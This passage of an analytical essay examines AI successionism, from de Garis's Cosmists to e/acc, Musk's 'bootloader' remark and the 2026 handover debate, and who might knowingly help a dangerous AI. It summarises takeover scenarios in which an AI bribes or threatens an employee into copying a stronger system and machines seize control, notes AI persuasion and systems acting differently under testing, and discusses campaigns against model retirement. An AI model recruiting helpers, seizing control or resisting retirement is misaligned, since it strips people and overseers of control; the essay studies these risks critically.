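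E/acc takes its name and part of its outlook from the British philosopher Nick Land, whose 1990s writings inspired accelerationism. Land described technology and capitalism as a single process that drives itself forward and will not always require people. According to Mind Matters (2026), a website hostile to such ideas, he considers capitalism uniquely suited to help bring about human extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen borrowed Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" and listed both Land and Verdon among his "patron saints".

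Yet Andreessen's manifesto celebrates human mastery, which is nearly the opposite of Land's view. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (Wright, 2026) summarises the manifesto's goal as fulfilling humanity's rightful destiny to master and civilise the cosmos. Many people who put "e/acc" in their social media profiles probably mean only that they like technology and dislike regulation, so the number who use the label is weak evidence of how many would accept being replaced.

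### A church for an AI god

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on Google's self-driving cars, went further than de Garis in one respect by founding a church, Way of the Future. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* dates the church to 2015 and quotes its aim as the "realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead" based on AI. Levandowski closed it around the end of 2020, and in 2023 he said he was reviving it.

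In a 2017 interview with *Wired*, Levandowski said he wanted control of the planet to pass peacefully from humans to whatever came next. He hoped the machine would see people as its "beloved elders" and take care of them. He wanted people to get on good terms with it in advance, whereas de Garis's Cosmists worship a god that may exterminate them and expect no favours from it. Levandowski's church used the most religious language of any current position, but it was among the least willing to accept human extinction.

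Critics apply the word "religion" much more widely. Wright calls transhumanism a "quasi-religion" among powerful people in technology, and Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* describes a new-age religion in which humanity is a transitional species. Verdon partly accepts the description. Sutton, though, presents succession mainly as a forecast, and someone could accept his four premises without feeling awe.

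### Musk's biological bootloader

In August 2014 Elon Musk tweeted, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer, loads the operating system and is then no longer needed. Ginevra Davis's *The Silicon Man*, in Arena Magazine, opens with the tweet. On 5 October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

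Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, collects some reactions to the post. The AI critic Gary Marcus found it terrifying and concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought it made Musk's endgame clear. Dean Ball, who works for Musk's competitor OpenAI, took him to mean that humanity is building a successor species. *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (International Business Times UK, 2026) gives a milder reading, that Musk was recasting his old warning while still stressing the risks of AI.

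Musk has changed his view since 2014 and now describes as a success something he once hoped was not true. But he doesn't say in this sentence that humans should die out, or even that they will. Parents can regard their children's achievements as their own success without wanting to disappear. Still, the metaphor suggests that humanity's important work ends once superintelligence exists, so the harsher readings are understandable.

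Musk's other statements are mixed. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that he recently repeated his view that people will become "like pet Labradors". The comparison suggests that people would lose control but survive, and would usually be cared for. Musk also founded a brain-implant company to help people merge with AI, which is a Cyborgist goal. He probably expects machines to outrank people and has grown more comfortable with the idea, but one sentence on social media is weak evidence that he is a Cosmist.

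### The positions side by side

| Position | Is there a duty to build? | Human extinction | Conditions on the successor | Religious language | Violence | Can humans become the successors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Garis's Cosmism | Yes | Accepted as a risk | Godlike intelligence | Yes | World war expected | Cyborgists try to |
| Faggella | Yes | Acceptable if the successor is worthy | Consciousness and continued growth | Cosmic, with no worship | Wants coordination to avoid a race | Not his main aim |
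| Sutton | No, succession is inevitable | Possible, but no reason for fear | None, though he hopes for good values | Little | Not predicted | Yes, with AI's help |
| Verdon (e/acc) | Yes, to help the universe | Acceptable | None | "Meta-religion" | Not predicted | Perhaps |
| Levandowski's church | To prepare for a god | Hopes to avoid it | Hopes for kindness | Worship | Wants a peaceful change | Not its aim |
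| Musk's 2026 post | Unclear | Unclear | None stated | None | None mentioned | Unclear, but he supports merging |

The closest parallel to de Garis's forecast of war comes from an opponent of succession, Émile P. Torres, one of the two critics who coined "TESCREAL". Torres argues that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want AI to take over, and that those who do have not thought hard about how the transition would go. Torres raises war only as a hypothesis, and advocates only debate and persuasion. De Garis had thought about the transition more than today's advocates seem to have, even if his answer was too dramatic.

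### The dispute over "AI successionism"

In Vox, Samuel defines AI successionists as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and the next step in cosmic evolution. By this definition, they think it is wrong to hold the machines back, or even to align them with human values, and would hand over the world to them even if humans went extinct. People can hold some of these views without the others. Faggella accepts most of them, but he would hold back an unworthy machine. Sutton mainly predicts that AI will succeed humanity and advises people to welcome it. Levandowski wants to hand over the world to machines but doesn't want humans to go extinct.

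The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström also discussed successionism in a 2026 article on his Substack. Torres (2026) replied to both writers in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*. Torres objects that the label covers only people who want separate, newly built machines to displace humanity, "like an invasive species". Many others in Silicon Valley reject that but want transformed human beings, with enhanced bodies or uploaded minds, to replace the present species. Readers who hear only about successionists may therefore think that everyone else in the industry is on humanity's side.

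Torres's two groups roughly match de Garis's Cosmists and Cyborgists. De Garis also agreed with Torres that the second group would be little comfort to people who wanted to stay as they were. The two groups may differ even less than they seem to. *Digital eugenics and the extinction of humanity*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that nobody can upload themselves, because a self cannot exist in two places at once. If that is right, someone who hopes to become the successor would only be replaced by a copy.

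Torres then separates the "coexistence view", in which posthumans live alongside ordinary people, from the "replacement view", in which posthumans replace them. Torres finds coexistence implausible because ordinary humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources. This prediction is a serious worry, but Torres tends to treat it as evidence of what people want. Torres lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as examples of "pro-extinctionists" who are not successionists, but concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out. Someone who supports human enhancement and wrongly expects coexistence may be careless about extinction without favouring it. De Garis's distinction between accepting a risk and wanting the result applies here too.

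Torres is right that "successionism" is too narrow a name for every view that could lead to a future without ordinary humans, but "pro-extinctionism" is too broad, because it covers people who would be appalled by extinction. It seems better to ask each person what they think should exist in the future and what risk they would take to get it.

### Handing over control

By November 2026 the argument had shifted from whether machines should replace humans to whether they should govern them. In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a vision in which people cede control of their future to a godlike AI and live on as the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct. An employee of a large AI company told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence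 existed, and that it was much better than everyone dying.

He would accept machine rule because it might keep people alive, whereas a Cosmist would risk human extinction to build the machines. Someone can support handing control to AI and still regard extinction as the worst possible outcome, although an AI with lasting control could go on to replace humans.

Teslo discusses the writer Scott Alexander, who has considered several forms of handover. *AI: "Handoverism"* (Parekh, 2026) lists five visions: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". As Teslo reads him, Alexander seems to favour "God", in which people would satisfy themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, then ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit. De Garis would say that nobody can ever be sure of this alignment, and Teslo also asks how anyone could know.

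Teslo also asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. This is a milder form of the Terrans' complaint about consent. People would survive a handover, but if they regretted it, they could take back control only with the AI's permission.

On 25 November, Mills reported in Axios, from unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She connected this with remarks by Amodei, the company's CEO, including one from February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will", and that society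 should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. Axios stood by the article.

Amodei mainly argued that the report confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is sound, since the passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go, but it becomes less reassuring as AI takes on more tasks. If AI systems did most of the research, finance and administration, people might keep the legal power to overrule them but no longer understand enough to use it. This could happen without anyone deciding to hand over control. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within five to twenty years humans "will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

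Commentators disagreed about whether to believe Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found that the denial matched his earlier public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. The remarks that Mills collected are weak grounds for saying that Amodei wants AI to rule, because they are mostly about particular kinds of work, and she also quotes him as saying that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. However, Mills's report was partly about his colleagues, and we can't tell from his denial what they think.

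Other executives rejected handover too. Altman called it a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said society should not be "okay" with it. Ball, who calls handover the "silent consensus", told Mills that it was extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, but that people don't always think it is good. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, denied that such a consensus existed. Boaz Barak of OpenAI proposed using trusted AI systems to monitor the others so that humans could stay in control.

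Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the alternatives to handing control to AI are all either worse or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence. If he is right, people face a choice much like the one de Garis described, between a ban and machines they can't control. But the people who reject a ban today mostly hope the machines will look after them.

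### What the numbers measure

According to Williams, Teslo has estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, and that the view is even more common inside AI companies. This estimate is one person's impression, not based on a sample or a fixed question, and it concerns handover rather than successionism. She writes that successionism does not seem popular or common, though she has overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them.

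Other observers' impressions also don't show what share of the field holds this view. Tech Policy Press quotes the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier as saying he often comes across AI workers who think exterminating humanity would be a good thing. Samuel found a room full of successionists, but Faggella had invited them.

The larger surveys measure what people expect, which is different from whether they share de Garis's view. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), using three versions of a question about extinction. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) covers the American public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapts one of the questions put to the researchers for an audience at Harvard.

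| Who answered | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 of the AI researchers, 2023 | Probability that AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5 per cent, mean 16.2 per cent |
| More than 1,000 American adults, 2023 | Whether "AI is likely to cause human extinction" | 47.9 per cent agreed |
| The Harvard audience, before the event | Much the same question as the researchers, but about "unimpeded" AI development | Median in the 40–60 per cent range, mean 50.5 per cent |

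None of these figures measures support for succession. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 or 50 per cent chance may be working hard to prevent it. The question put to researchers also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so the answers can't distinguish replacement from a handover that went badly. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, which probably explains part of its much higher figure. De Garis did ask his lecture audiences what they wanted, though his votes had the faults already described.

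The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll is better, though indirect, evidence of what the public wants. Few Americans favoured fast, unregulated development, and even those who did are not necessarily successionists. They may, for example, want faster progress because they expect it to cure diseases.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. They found that optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. In one comparison, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable. De Garis's Cosmists and Terrans, by contrast, would agree that artilects might kill everyone and fight over whether building them was worth that risk. Guests on one podcast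 don't represent the whole public, but so far the main argument about AI does not seem to be the one de Garis predicted.

### Influence and independent arrival

De Garis published the core of his idea before any of these advocates became known for theirs, but they did not necessarily get it from him. Hans Moravec had a similar idea first. Wright quotes a 1987 paper in which Moravec looked forward to machines "in whom we can take pride" as humanity's descendants. Sutton's 2023 lecture on succession drew on a later book by Moravec, which advises people to "bow out when we can no longer contribute". E/acc took its ideas from Land and from thermodynamics. The basic idea is much older. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that humans were creating their own successors in machines, and he called for a war to the death against them, a position de Garis would call Terran.

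Faggella is the most likely of these advocates to have been influenced by de Garis, since he asks almost the same question about which intelligence should come next and has spent years interviewing futurists about it. But his conditions and his flame of consciousness are not in de Garis's manuscript, so any influence was probably on how Faggella framed the question.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that AI's progress and risks are painful to think about, so people will be drawn to ideologies that present replacement by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Sutton's pride in our offspring and Davis's suggestion that humans evolved to "mine the silicon" would both relieve that discomfort. If Kulveit is right, successionist ideas are likely to keep reappearing. His explanation fits de Garis less well, because de Garis's belief in artilects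 left him lying awake over the war. It also doesn't show whether successionists are right.

The Lifeboat Foundation also applied more recent language about AI to de Garis, taking the title of its June 2026 interview with him from the bootloader metaphor that Musk had made famous in 2014.

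## Cosmists as a model of people who knowingly side with machines

Today's advocates of AI succession mostly give talks, write posts and hold symposiums. De Garis expected a more organised faction that would pay for artilects, build them and fight for them. These Cosmists understand the danger and help the machines anyway. That makes them different from the helpers people usually imagine when they worry about who would side with a dangerous AI against other humans, which are people the machine has tricked or bribed.

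### Who joins and what they bring

De Garis expects scientists to join first, because they will share his awe and his wish for a scientific religion. They also know how to build artilects. The leaders of the AI industry bring money and organisation. De Garis had met people like them at the World Economic Forum in Davos and calls them "mountains of ego". He thinks someone who has devoted a career to intelligent machines will not abandon them to calm the public. He also says Cosmism will be "very much in their self-interest", though he accepts that some of them may become Terrans.

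De Garis thinks weapons researchers would give the Cosmists state protection, because a government that fears its rivals will keep its laboratories open even if most citizens want them closed. Civilian researchers under pressure could then move into military work.

De Garis counts all these people as Cosmists as long as they favour building artilects, but their motives differ. The scientist longs for the artilect, while the executive may mainly care about the company and the weapons researcher may mainly fear a foreign army. An executive who could earn as much from safer machines would have little reason to defy a ban, and a weapons researcher might stop if the rival country did. The committed core is therefore probably much smaller than the whole group.

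De Garis expects Terran researchers to resign, which would make this core more important. If a laboratory has 100 researchers, 20 of them Cosmists, and 60 of the others leave, the Cosmists go from a fifth of the staff to half without anyone changing their mind.

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine the same process in a company. The paper presents short scenarios to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill nearly everyone. In one, robotics firms come into conflict with governments, and employees begin to trust their employer's robots to protect them more than they trust their country. Those who disagree quit, and only people open to strongly anti-establishment views remain, a process they call "evaporative cooling". The scenario is fictional, but the process is plausible and doesn't require a secret society. It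 doesn't depend on Cosmism either, since the employees don't worship machines, and it could make a group more extreme in almost any belief.

### Why de Garis relies on a small elite

De Garis hopes that Cosmism will win over millions of people and thinks it may sway billions. But once governments had banned advanced artilects, a mass movement would be of little use. Most people would have sided with the Terrans by then, so the Cosmists could not win by voting, and public support would only help the police find them.

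The ban also drives out people who joined for a career or a salary. De Garis says that those who remain will have to be more fanatical and better organised. If the Terrans destroy them, he expects their successors to learn from their mistakes and hate the Terrans even more.

He therefore puts his hopes in a secret society. "Only a few hundred dedicated Cosmist genii" would be enough to create artilects, he writes. The society would choose them for loyalty as well as brilliance, then perhaps admit nobody new for many years. On this view, the group can be small because building an artilect takes skill, and a finished artilect would not need many supporters.

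De Garis acknowledges that the plan's reliance on secrecy is a weakness. He expects the research to take many years, and he says that a single leak could destroy the group and becomes more likely with time. Suppose the group has 300 members, and each has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it in any year, by accident or on purpose. The group would have about a 74 per cent chance of staying secret for one year and a 5 per cent chance of staying secret for ten.

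The plan also requires artilects to be cheap to build. De Garis assumed that molecular engineering would let a few people make a hand-held machine with far more processing power than a brain. The leading AI companies of 2026 employ thousands of people and run data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Costs may fall far enough for small groups to catch up, but for now a few Cosmists inside a large laboratory would have much better equipment than a few hundred in hiding. De Garis remarked in passing that weapons laboratories might become "hotbeds" of Cosmism, and this is probably a better guide to the danger than his asteroid colony.

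Even the colonists would not always side with a machine. De Garis imagines that their first artilects might want to leave the rooms where the colonists built them, and that the Cosmist "masters" might refuse because they would fear for their own lives and because the Terrans might notice. The colonists could thus be the first people to imprison an artilect, even though they are the most devoted to artilects.

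### Other reasons to help a machine

The more familiar worry is about a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with human interests. It might need people to do things it could not, such as entering a building, signing a contract or approving a change to its safeguards. Its helpers would be dealing with a machine that already exists and can talk to them, whereas the Cosmists are loyal to one that nobody has built.

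Critch and Tsimerman describe two kinds of helper in a scenario where an AI itself decides to kill. The first is an impressionable employee of an AI company. Another company's social media system sends the employee a slightly threatening robot with a bag of cash, and the employee, who wants the money and is afraid to refuse, hands over a copy of a more capable system. The second kind appears when the two systems announce that they have taken control. A minority of humanity, "more than a few percent" but less than half, accepts them as the new government to be on the winning side. This minority includes employees of the company that made the robots, who know what the machines can do. The minority wins a world war with the machines' help, and later the machines kill it too.

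Nobody in that story has to believe that the machines deserve to rule. The single employee matters to the outcome because they have access, and an indifferent person with access could do much more harm than a convinced Cosmist without it.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, has given people another reason to side with AI. *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Hinton believes today's systems have subjective experience, and that it is hypocritical to give them fewer rights than people have. He adds that people should make the machines care about us, and that otherwise "we're toast". As evidence for consciousness, he points out that AI systems behave differently when they detect a test. This evidence is weak, since a program could detect a test without feeling anything. Unlike a Cosmist, Hinton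 clearly puts human survival first.

Hinton and a Cosmist might still ask for some of the same things. One of de Garis's correspondents proposed destroying any artilect that recognised itself in a mirror. De Garis answered that the man had overlooked "silicon rights" and that many Cosmists would call it murder. It is therefore impossible to tell, from the demand alone, whether someone who campaigns against switching off a machine is a Cosmist, believes in equal rights or simply likes the machine.

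| Helper | What the helper believes about the danger | What the helper wants | What would probably end the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmist | The machine may kill everyone | A godlike being to exist | Proof that the machine is unworthy |
| Deceived person | There is none | To do a job or a good deed | The truth |
| Paid person | There may be some | Money | A better offer or the fear of prison |
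| Threatened person | Refusing is more dangerous than helping | Safety | Protection |
| Attached user | There is little or none | To keep a companion | A good replacement or a loss of trust |
| Person hoping to be spared | The machine may win | To survive | Signs that it will lose or spare nobody |

Warnings work well on people who have been deceived, but badly on Cosmists. A vivid account of a machine powerful enough to end humanity might even attract Cosmists, since they admire power on that scale. Bribes and threats from a machine or a government are also less likely to move them.

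Some Cosmists expect a reward, such as an executive whose fortune depends on the research. Devout scientists, who do not expect to become artilects or live among them, still gain a sense of purpose and perhaps fame, as de Garis did. But these come from the work rather than the machine, so an AI would have little to promise them.

### How a Cosmist could recognise a worthy artilect

Cosmists accept the risk of billions of deaths because they believe an artilect would be worth more than humanity, so they should help only a machine that really is worth more. De Garis gives them no way to identify such a machine, since he requires only that an artilect be enormously intelligent and holds that people could never understand one.

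The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. One machine might have a rich conscious life and spend it on discoveries and works of art that no human could follow. Another, equally powerful, might feel nothing and devote its whole intelligence to filling space with copies of one meaningless pattern. If Bostrom is right, the second machine is as possible as the first. It would need physics, engineering and a knowledge of human psychology to carry out its plan, so it would do just as well on any test of ability.

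Suppose that one powerful machine in ten would be worthy. If every machine passes a test, worthy or not, then a machine that passes still has a one in ten chance of being worthy. If all the worthy machines passed but half of the worthless ones failed, the chance would rise to about 18 per cent. But a worthless machine that wanted help would have good reason to learn what the Cosmists were looking for, and could do so by reading de Garis. It would talk about the stars and the next step in evolution, and it would be more convincing the better it understood people.

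Cosmists would also have trouble heeding the usual warning signs. If a machine lied to its makers or killed some of them, most people would conclude that its aims were bad. A Cosmist can always answer that the machine has reasons beyond human understanding. De Garis even allows that artilects might exterminate humanity "perhaps for no reason at all". Because their doctrine can excuse any behaviour, Cosmists are easier to exploit than people who have never heard of it.

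A careful Cosmist could infer that a machine asking for human help is not yet an artilect, since a being trillions of trillions of times above the human level would hardly need a few hundred human allies. The Cosmist would be backing a forerunner in the hope that it became something better. But a forerunner that only wanted to preserve itself might prevent anyone from building a worthier successor, and then a consistent Cosmist ought to oppose it. On this reasoning, Cosmists should be harder to recruit than they first appear, though real believers might not reason this carefully if they thought their god was talking to them.

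De Garis's followers could try to solve the problem in several ways, each of which changes the doctrine.

Cosmists could say that every artilect is worthy because intelligence itself is what matters. They would then need no test of an artilect's aims, and their doctrine would survive intact, but they would have to regard even the machine with the meaningless pattern as worth the loss of the human race. Few people who share de Garis's awe at what artilects might discover would be happy with that.

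Cosmists could instead argue that a sufficiently intelligent being would work out what is truly good and pursue it. Some philosophers think that any rational mind can discover moral truths. On this view, a test of intelligence would also be a test of worth, and people would have some reason to expect decent treatment from artilects. But de Garis's forecast depends on people being unable to count on such treatment. A Cosmist could keep the forecast by holding that true morality permits artilects to exterminate humanity, but would need an argument for that claim, which de Garis does not provide.

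A third way is to set conditions in advance, as Faggella does when he requires a successor to be conscious. Cosmists could then refuse to build a machine that fails the conditions, but the Terrans' argument from complexity applies to any attempt to check them. And if human standards are good enough for deciding which artilects deserve to exist, it is harder to dismiss those same standards when they imply that human lives matter.

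*Eigenism* (2026), a paper on ethics for a future shared by humans and AI, contains a condition that would be easier to check. The paper gives the most moral weight to individuals who bring something irreplaceable to a community, and it counts only wellbeing that is connected to others. People could at least observe whether a machine took part in their common life. De Garis's artilect, which may care no more about people than about mosquitoes, would fail this test, so anyone who adopted the standard would no longer be a Cosmist.

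The most cautious reply is to refuse all help until people understand the machine. If de Garis is right that they never will, the Cosmist refuses forever and behaves exactly like a Terran. If he is wrong and researchers learn to identify a machine's aims, the Terrans' main argument also weakens, and the two sides could settle much of their dispute by checking what those aims are.

Finally, the Cosmists could proceed in small steps. De Garis expects people to understand the earliest artilects reasonably well. People could check the first generation, the first could check the second, and so on up to minds that no human could judge. This fits his picture of progress and requires only patience. But mistakes accumulate. If each judgement has a 95 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that twenty in a row are correct is only about 36 per cent. After the first few steps, people would also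 have to trust the machines' judgements.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-known case of scientists joining a group that planned mass death is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that Shoko Asahara founded in the 1980s. In March 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Its senior members included a heart surgeon and graduates in physics, chemistry and biology from some of the country's best universities.

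The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed former members of Aum Shinrikyo for *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999). Many had joined because their careers felt empty and they wanted a spiritual life that science had not given them. De Garis gives a similar account of why a scientist might need Cosmism. Aum is good evidence that an advanced education does not protect people against apocalyptic beliefs, and that some technically trained people will use their skills to kill for those beliefs.

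Aum's followers otherwise had very different motives from a Cosmist's. They followed a living guru, Asahara, who claimed to have reached enlightenment and promised it to them. He taught that killing could help the victim's soul to a better rebirth, so his followers could tell themselves that they were helping the people they killed. They also expected the faithful to survive the coming catastrophe and rebuild the world. Aum's example suggests that people who kill for a cosmic purpose usually want such comforts. De Garis offers none of them, which is a reason to doubt that his version of Cosmism would attract many recruits.

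Aum's numbers fit de Garis's idea of an elite better. It had roughly 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia, but a small inner circle planned the attacks without most members' knowledge. Japanese courts sentenced 13 people to death. But the movement therefore depended on deception. Thousands gave it money and labour without knowingly accepting what the leaders were doing, whereas de Garis's Cosmists are supposed to know from the start.

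Aum had a great deal of money, trained staff and years to work, but most of its ambitions came to nothing. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 Center for a New American Security study, found a long record of failures and accidents alongside the successes. Building an artilect in secret would be far harder than anything Aum attempted.

De Garis thinks pressure hardens a faction, and he expects each defeated generation of Cosmists to produce a more dangerous one. Aum's leaders ordered the subway attack when they were expecting police raids, so pressure probably did bring the violence forward. But the raids then left the group unable to repeat it, and its successor groups, which still exist, have carried out no comparable attack in three decades. Aum therefore gives little support to his prediction about later generations.

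One case cannot show how common such groups are. Researchers study Aum because it killed people, and many other movements have predicted the end of the world without trying to cause it.

### The campaign to save GPT-4o

Far more people have recently sided with a machine for reasons unrelated to Cosmism. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a chatbot model that many users found warm and attentive, with GPT-5. Users protested under the slogan "#keep4o", and OpenAI brought the old model back for paying customers, then removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

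*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collects comments Japanese and English speakers posted at the time of the first change. One Japanese user called the old model "a friend of my heart" and reported crying all morning. An English speaker compared its removal to losing a companion. Others complained only that the new model reasoned badly.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of emotional attachment in about 27 per cent and of practical dependence, such as reliance on the model for work, in about 13 per cent. Nearly half of the posts that showed practical dependence also showed attachment. About two thirds of all the posts showed neither. Some users objected on principle to a company taking away their choice.

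*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger sample, roughly 57,400 posts, by theme. About 15 per cent described experiences with GPT-4o, a similar share concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it, and about 11 per cent discussed collective action. Both studies count posts rather than people, so a few persistent campaigners could have written a large share of them.

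*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes supporters of the campaign who were still posting daily in October. One of them, who uses the name BlueBeba, had just proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. OpenAI would then no longer have to run the model itself. BlueBeba did not ask for the training data or methods, and compared the request to keeping a finished dish without demanding the recipe.

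None of these people asked for humanity to be replaced, and most of them probably saw GPT-4o as harmless. Their protest shows that thousands of people can defend a machine without having an ideology. It also shows that such defenders may achieve little, since they delayed the model's retirement by some months but did not prevent it. Their request for the weights would matter more if the system were dangerous, because a company cannot recall a model that strangers have copied. People who only wanted to keep a friend could then unintentionally help make a dangerous system impossible to recall, which a Cosmist would do deliberately.

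People inside a company can become attached to its AI too. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, a chatbot he was testing, was a person. He published his conversations with it and brought in a lawyer to represent it, and Google dismissed him. Lemoine had more access than any petitioner. He acted openly, out of concern for a being he thought was kind, whereas a Cosmist would not have needed to believe that to side with it.

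Some campaigns for AI products involve even less loyalty to a machine. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire ChatGPT's older voice modes on 11 December. *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), a petition on Change.org, asks the company to keep them alongside the new mode for work, education and accessibility. The organisers say they don't want to stop innovation. They are customers who dislike losing a product they rely on, and their signatures shouldn't be counted as support for machines against people.

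### What the machine contributes

De Garis came close to predicting such campaigns. He wrote in 2001 that some people would have better relationships with their talking machines than with other people. But he expected the machines' growing intelligence to turn their owners into Terrans, and did not consider that owners might defend machines they were fond of.

He also knew that a machine could recruit helpers for itself through "bribes, threats, inspiration". Yet he never connected this to his account of the Cosmists, who reach their views by reading and thinking about the universe. In his scenario, the faction forms before any artilect exists, so artilects play no part in forming it.

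*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises a school of thought whose members expect a superintelligence to know exactly what to say to make people do what it wants, so that even letting it send emails would give it vast power. If they are right, a dangerous AI could persuade almost anyone to help it and would not need to find Cosmists. This prediction concerns a system that does not exist, and persuasive skill may have limits, since even the best human persuaders fail with most people.

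The evidence on existing systems is more modest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built to respond to feelings can lead its users to oppose its retirement. GPT-4o's defenders fit that description, though this could have happened without any intent on the model's part. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites controlled debates in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had a few basic facts about the other person. It also cites an experiment with about 5,000 users of X, in which turning on the algorithmic feed shifted people's political attitudes, and the shift lasted after they turned it off. Changing someone's political opinion is very different from persuading them to accept human extinction, but small changes in many people could produce the partial sympathisers whom de Garis mostly leaves out.

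De Garis admits that he drew the two camps in black and white "for dramatic effect", and that real opinions would be spread smoothly between them. The people in between may matter most in practice. An engineer who would never release a dangerous system might fail to report a colleague who was about to. A manager who thinks that machines will eventually inherit the world may not bother to pay for another safety test.

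*Eigenism* describes a similar danger as the "temptation of replacement". If the resources that keep one human being alive could support many contented digital minds, a utilitarian may conclude that humanity should let them replace it. The paper notes that this need not involve violence, because people could stand by while economic forces reduced human influence. Standing by requires no special skill or secret society and exposes nobody to arrest, so it could involve far more people than de Garis's faction.

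Critch and Tsimerman give ideology a limited place in their scenarios. They divide the ways AI could kill nearly everyone into five groups: unintended killing, and killing intended by a state, an institution, individuals or the AI itself. Something like Cosmism appears only among the individuals, some of whom want a "fresh start" for AI without humanity's flaws. Others in the same scenario want revenge for past evils, an end to human suffering, or the feeling of ultimate power. Even those who want a fresh start are more extreme than the Cosmists, who accept the risk of extinction but don't seek it. In the unintended scenario, robots gain legal rights and take over the economy, farming becomes less profitable than solar panels, and most people starve. These scenarios are illustrations, so the number in which an idea appears doesn't show how likely it is.

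*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and suggests that a movement urging humanity to let AI set its goals might soon gain support. Such a movement could take control from people without any machine seizing it. The paper doesn't estimate how many people hold such views, and its example of an organised religion, Levandowski's church, stayed small. It suggests that humanity should change its highest goals as slowly as it has usually changed its religions, so that people have time to see whether the new goals do them any good.

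### What would count for or against the model

De Garis was right that someone can understand the danger of a machine and still want it built, since he did so himself, and a few people in today's AI industry talk the same way. He was also right that a small number of skilled people in the right place could matter more than a large following. His model is a much weaker guide to who would help a dangerous AI. People would more likely help one for money or out of affection, fear or carelessness, since those who would knowingly give up everyone's life for a machine and expect nothing in return seem very rare.

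A single clear case would show that such people act as well as talk. Someone with access to a powerful system would have to help it against its developers, and letters or messages written beforehand would have to show that this person thought the system might kill people and that helping it was worth those deaths. Investigators would also have to rule out payment, threats, attachment and any hope of joining the machine. No publicly known case fits. If many insiders are caught helping AI systems and nearly all turn out to have done it for money or out of affection, the model will look like a poor description of the problem.

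When governments restrict AI, researchers could test de Garis's prediction that the people who remain in the field will be more committed to artilects and that some will continue illegally. Surveys of the same laboratories before and after a wave of resignations could show whether the remaining staff are more committed. If most enthusiasts moved to permitted work, his secret society would have few people left to choose from.

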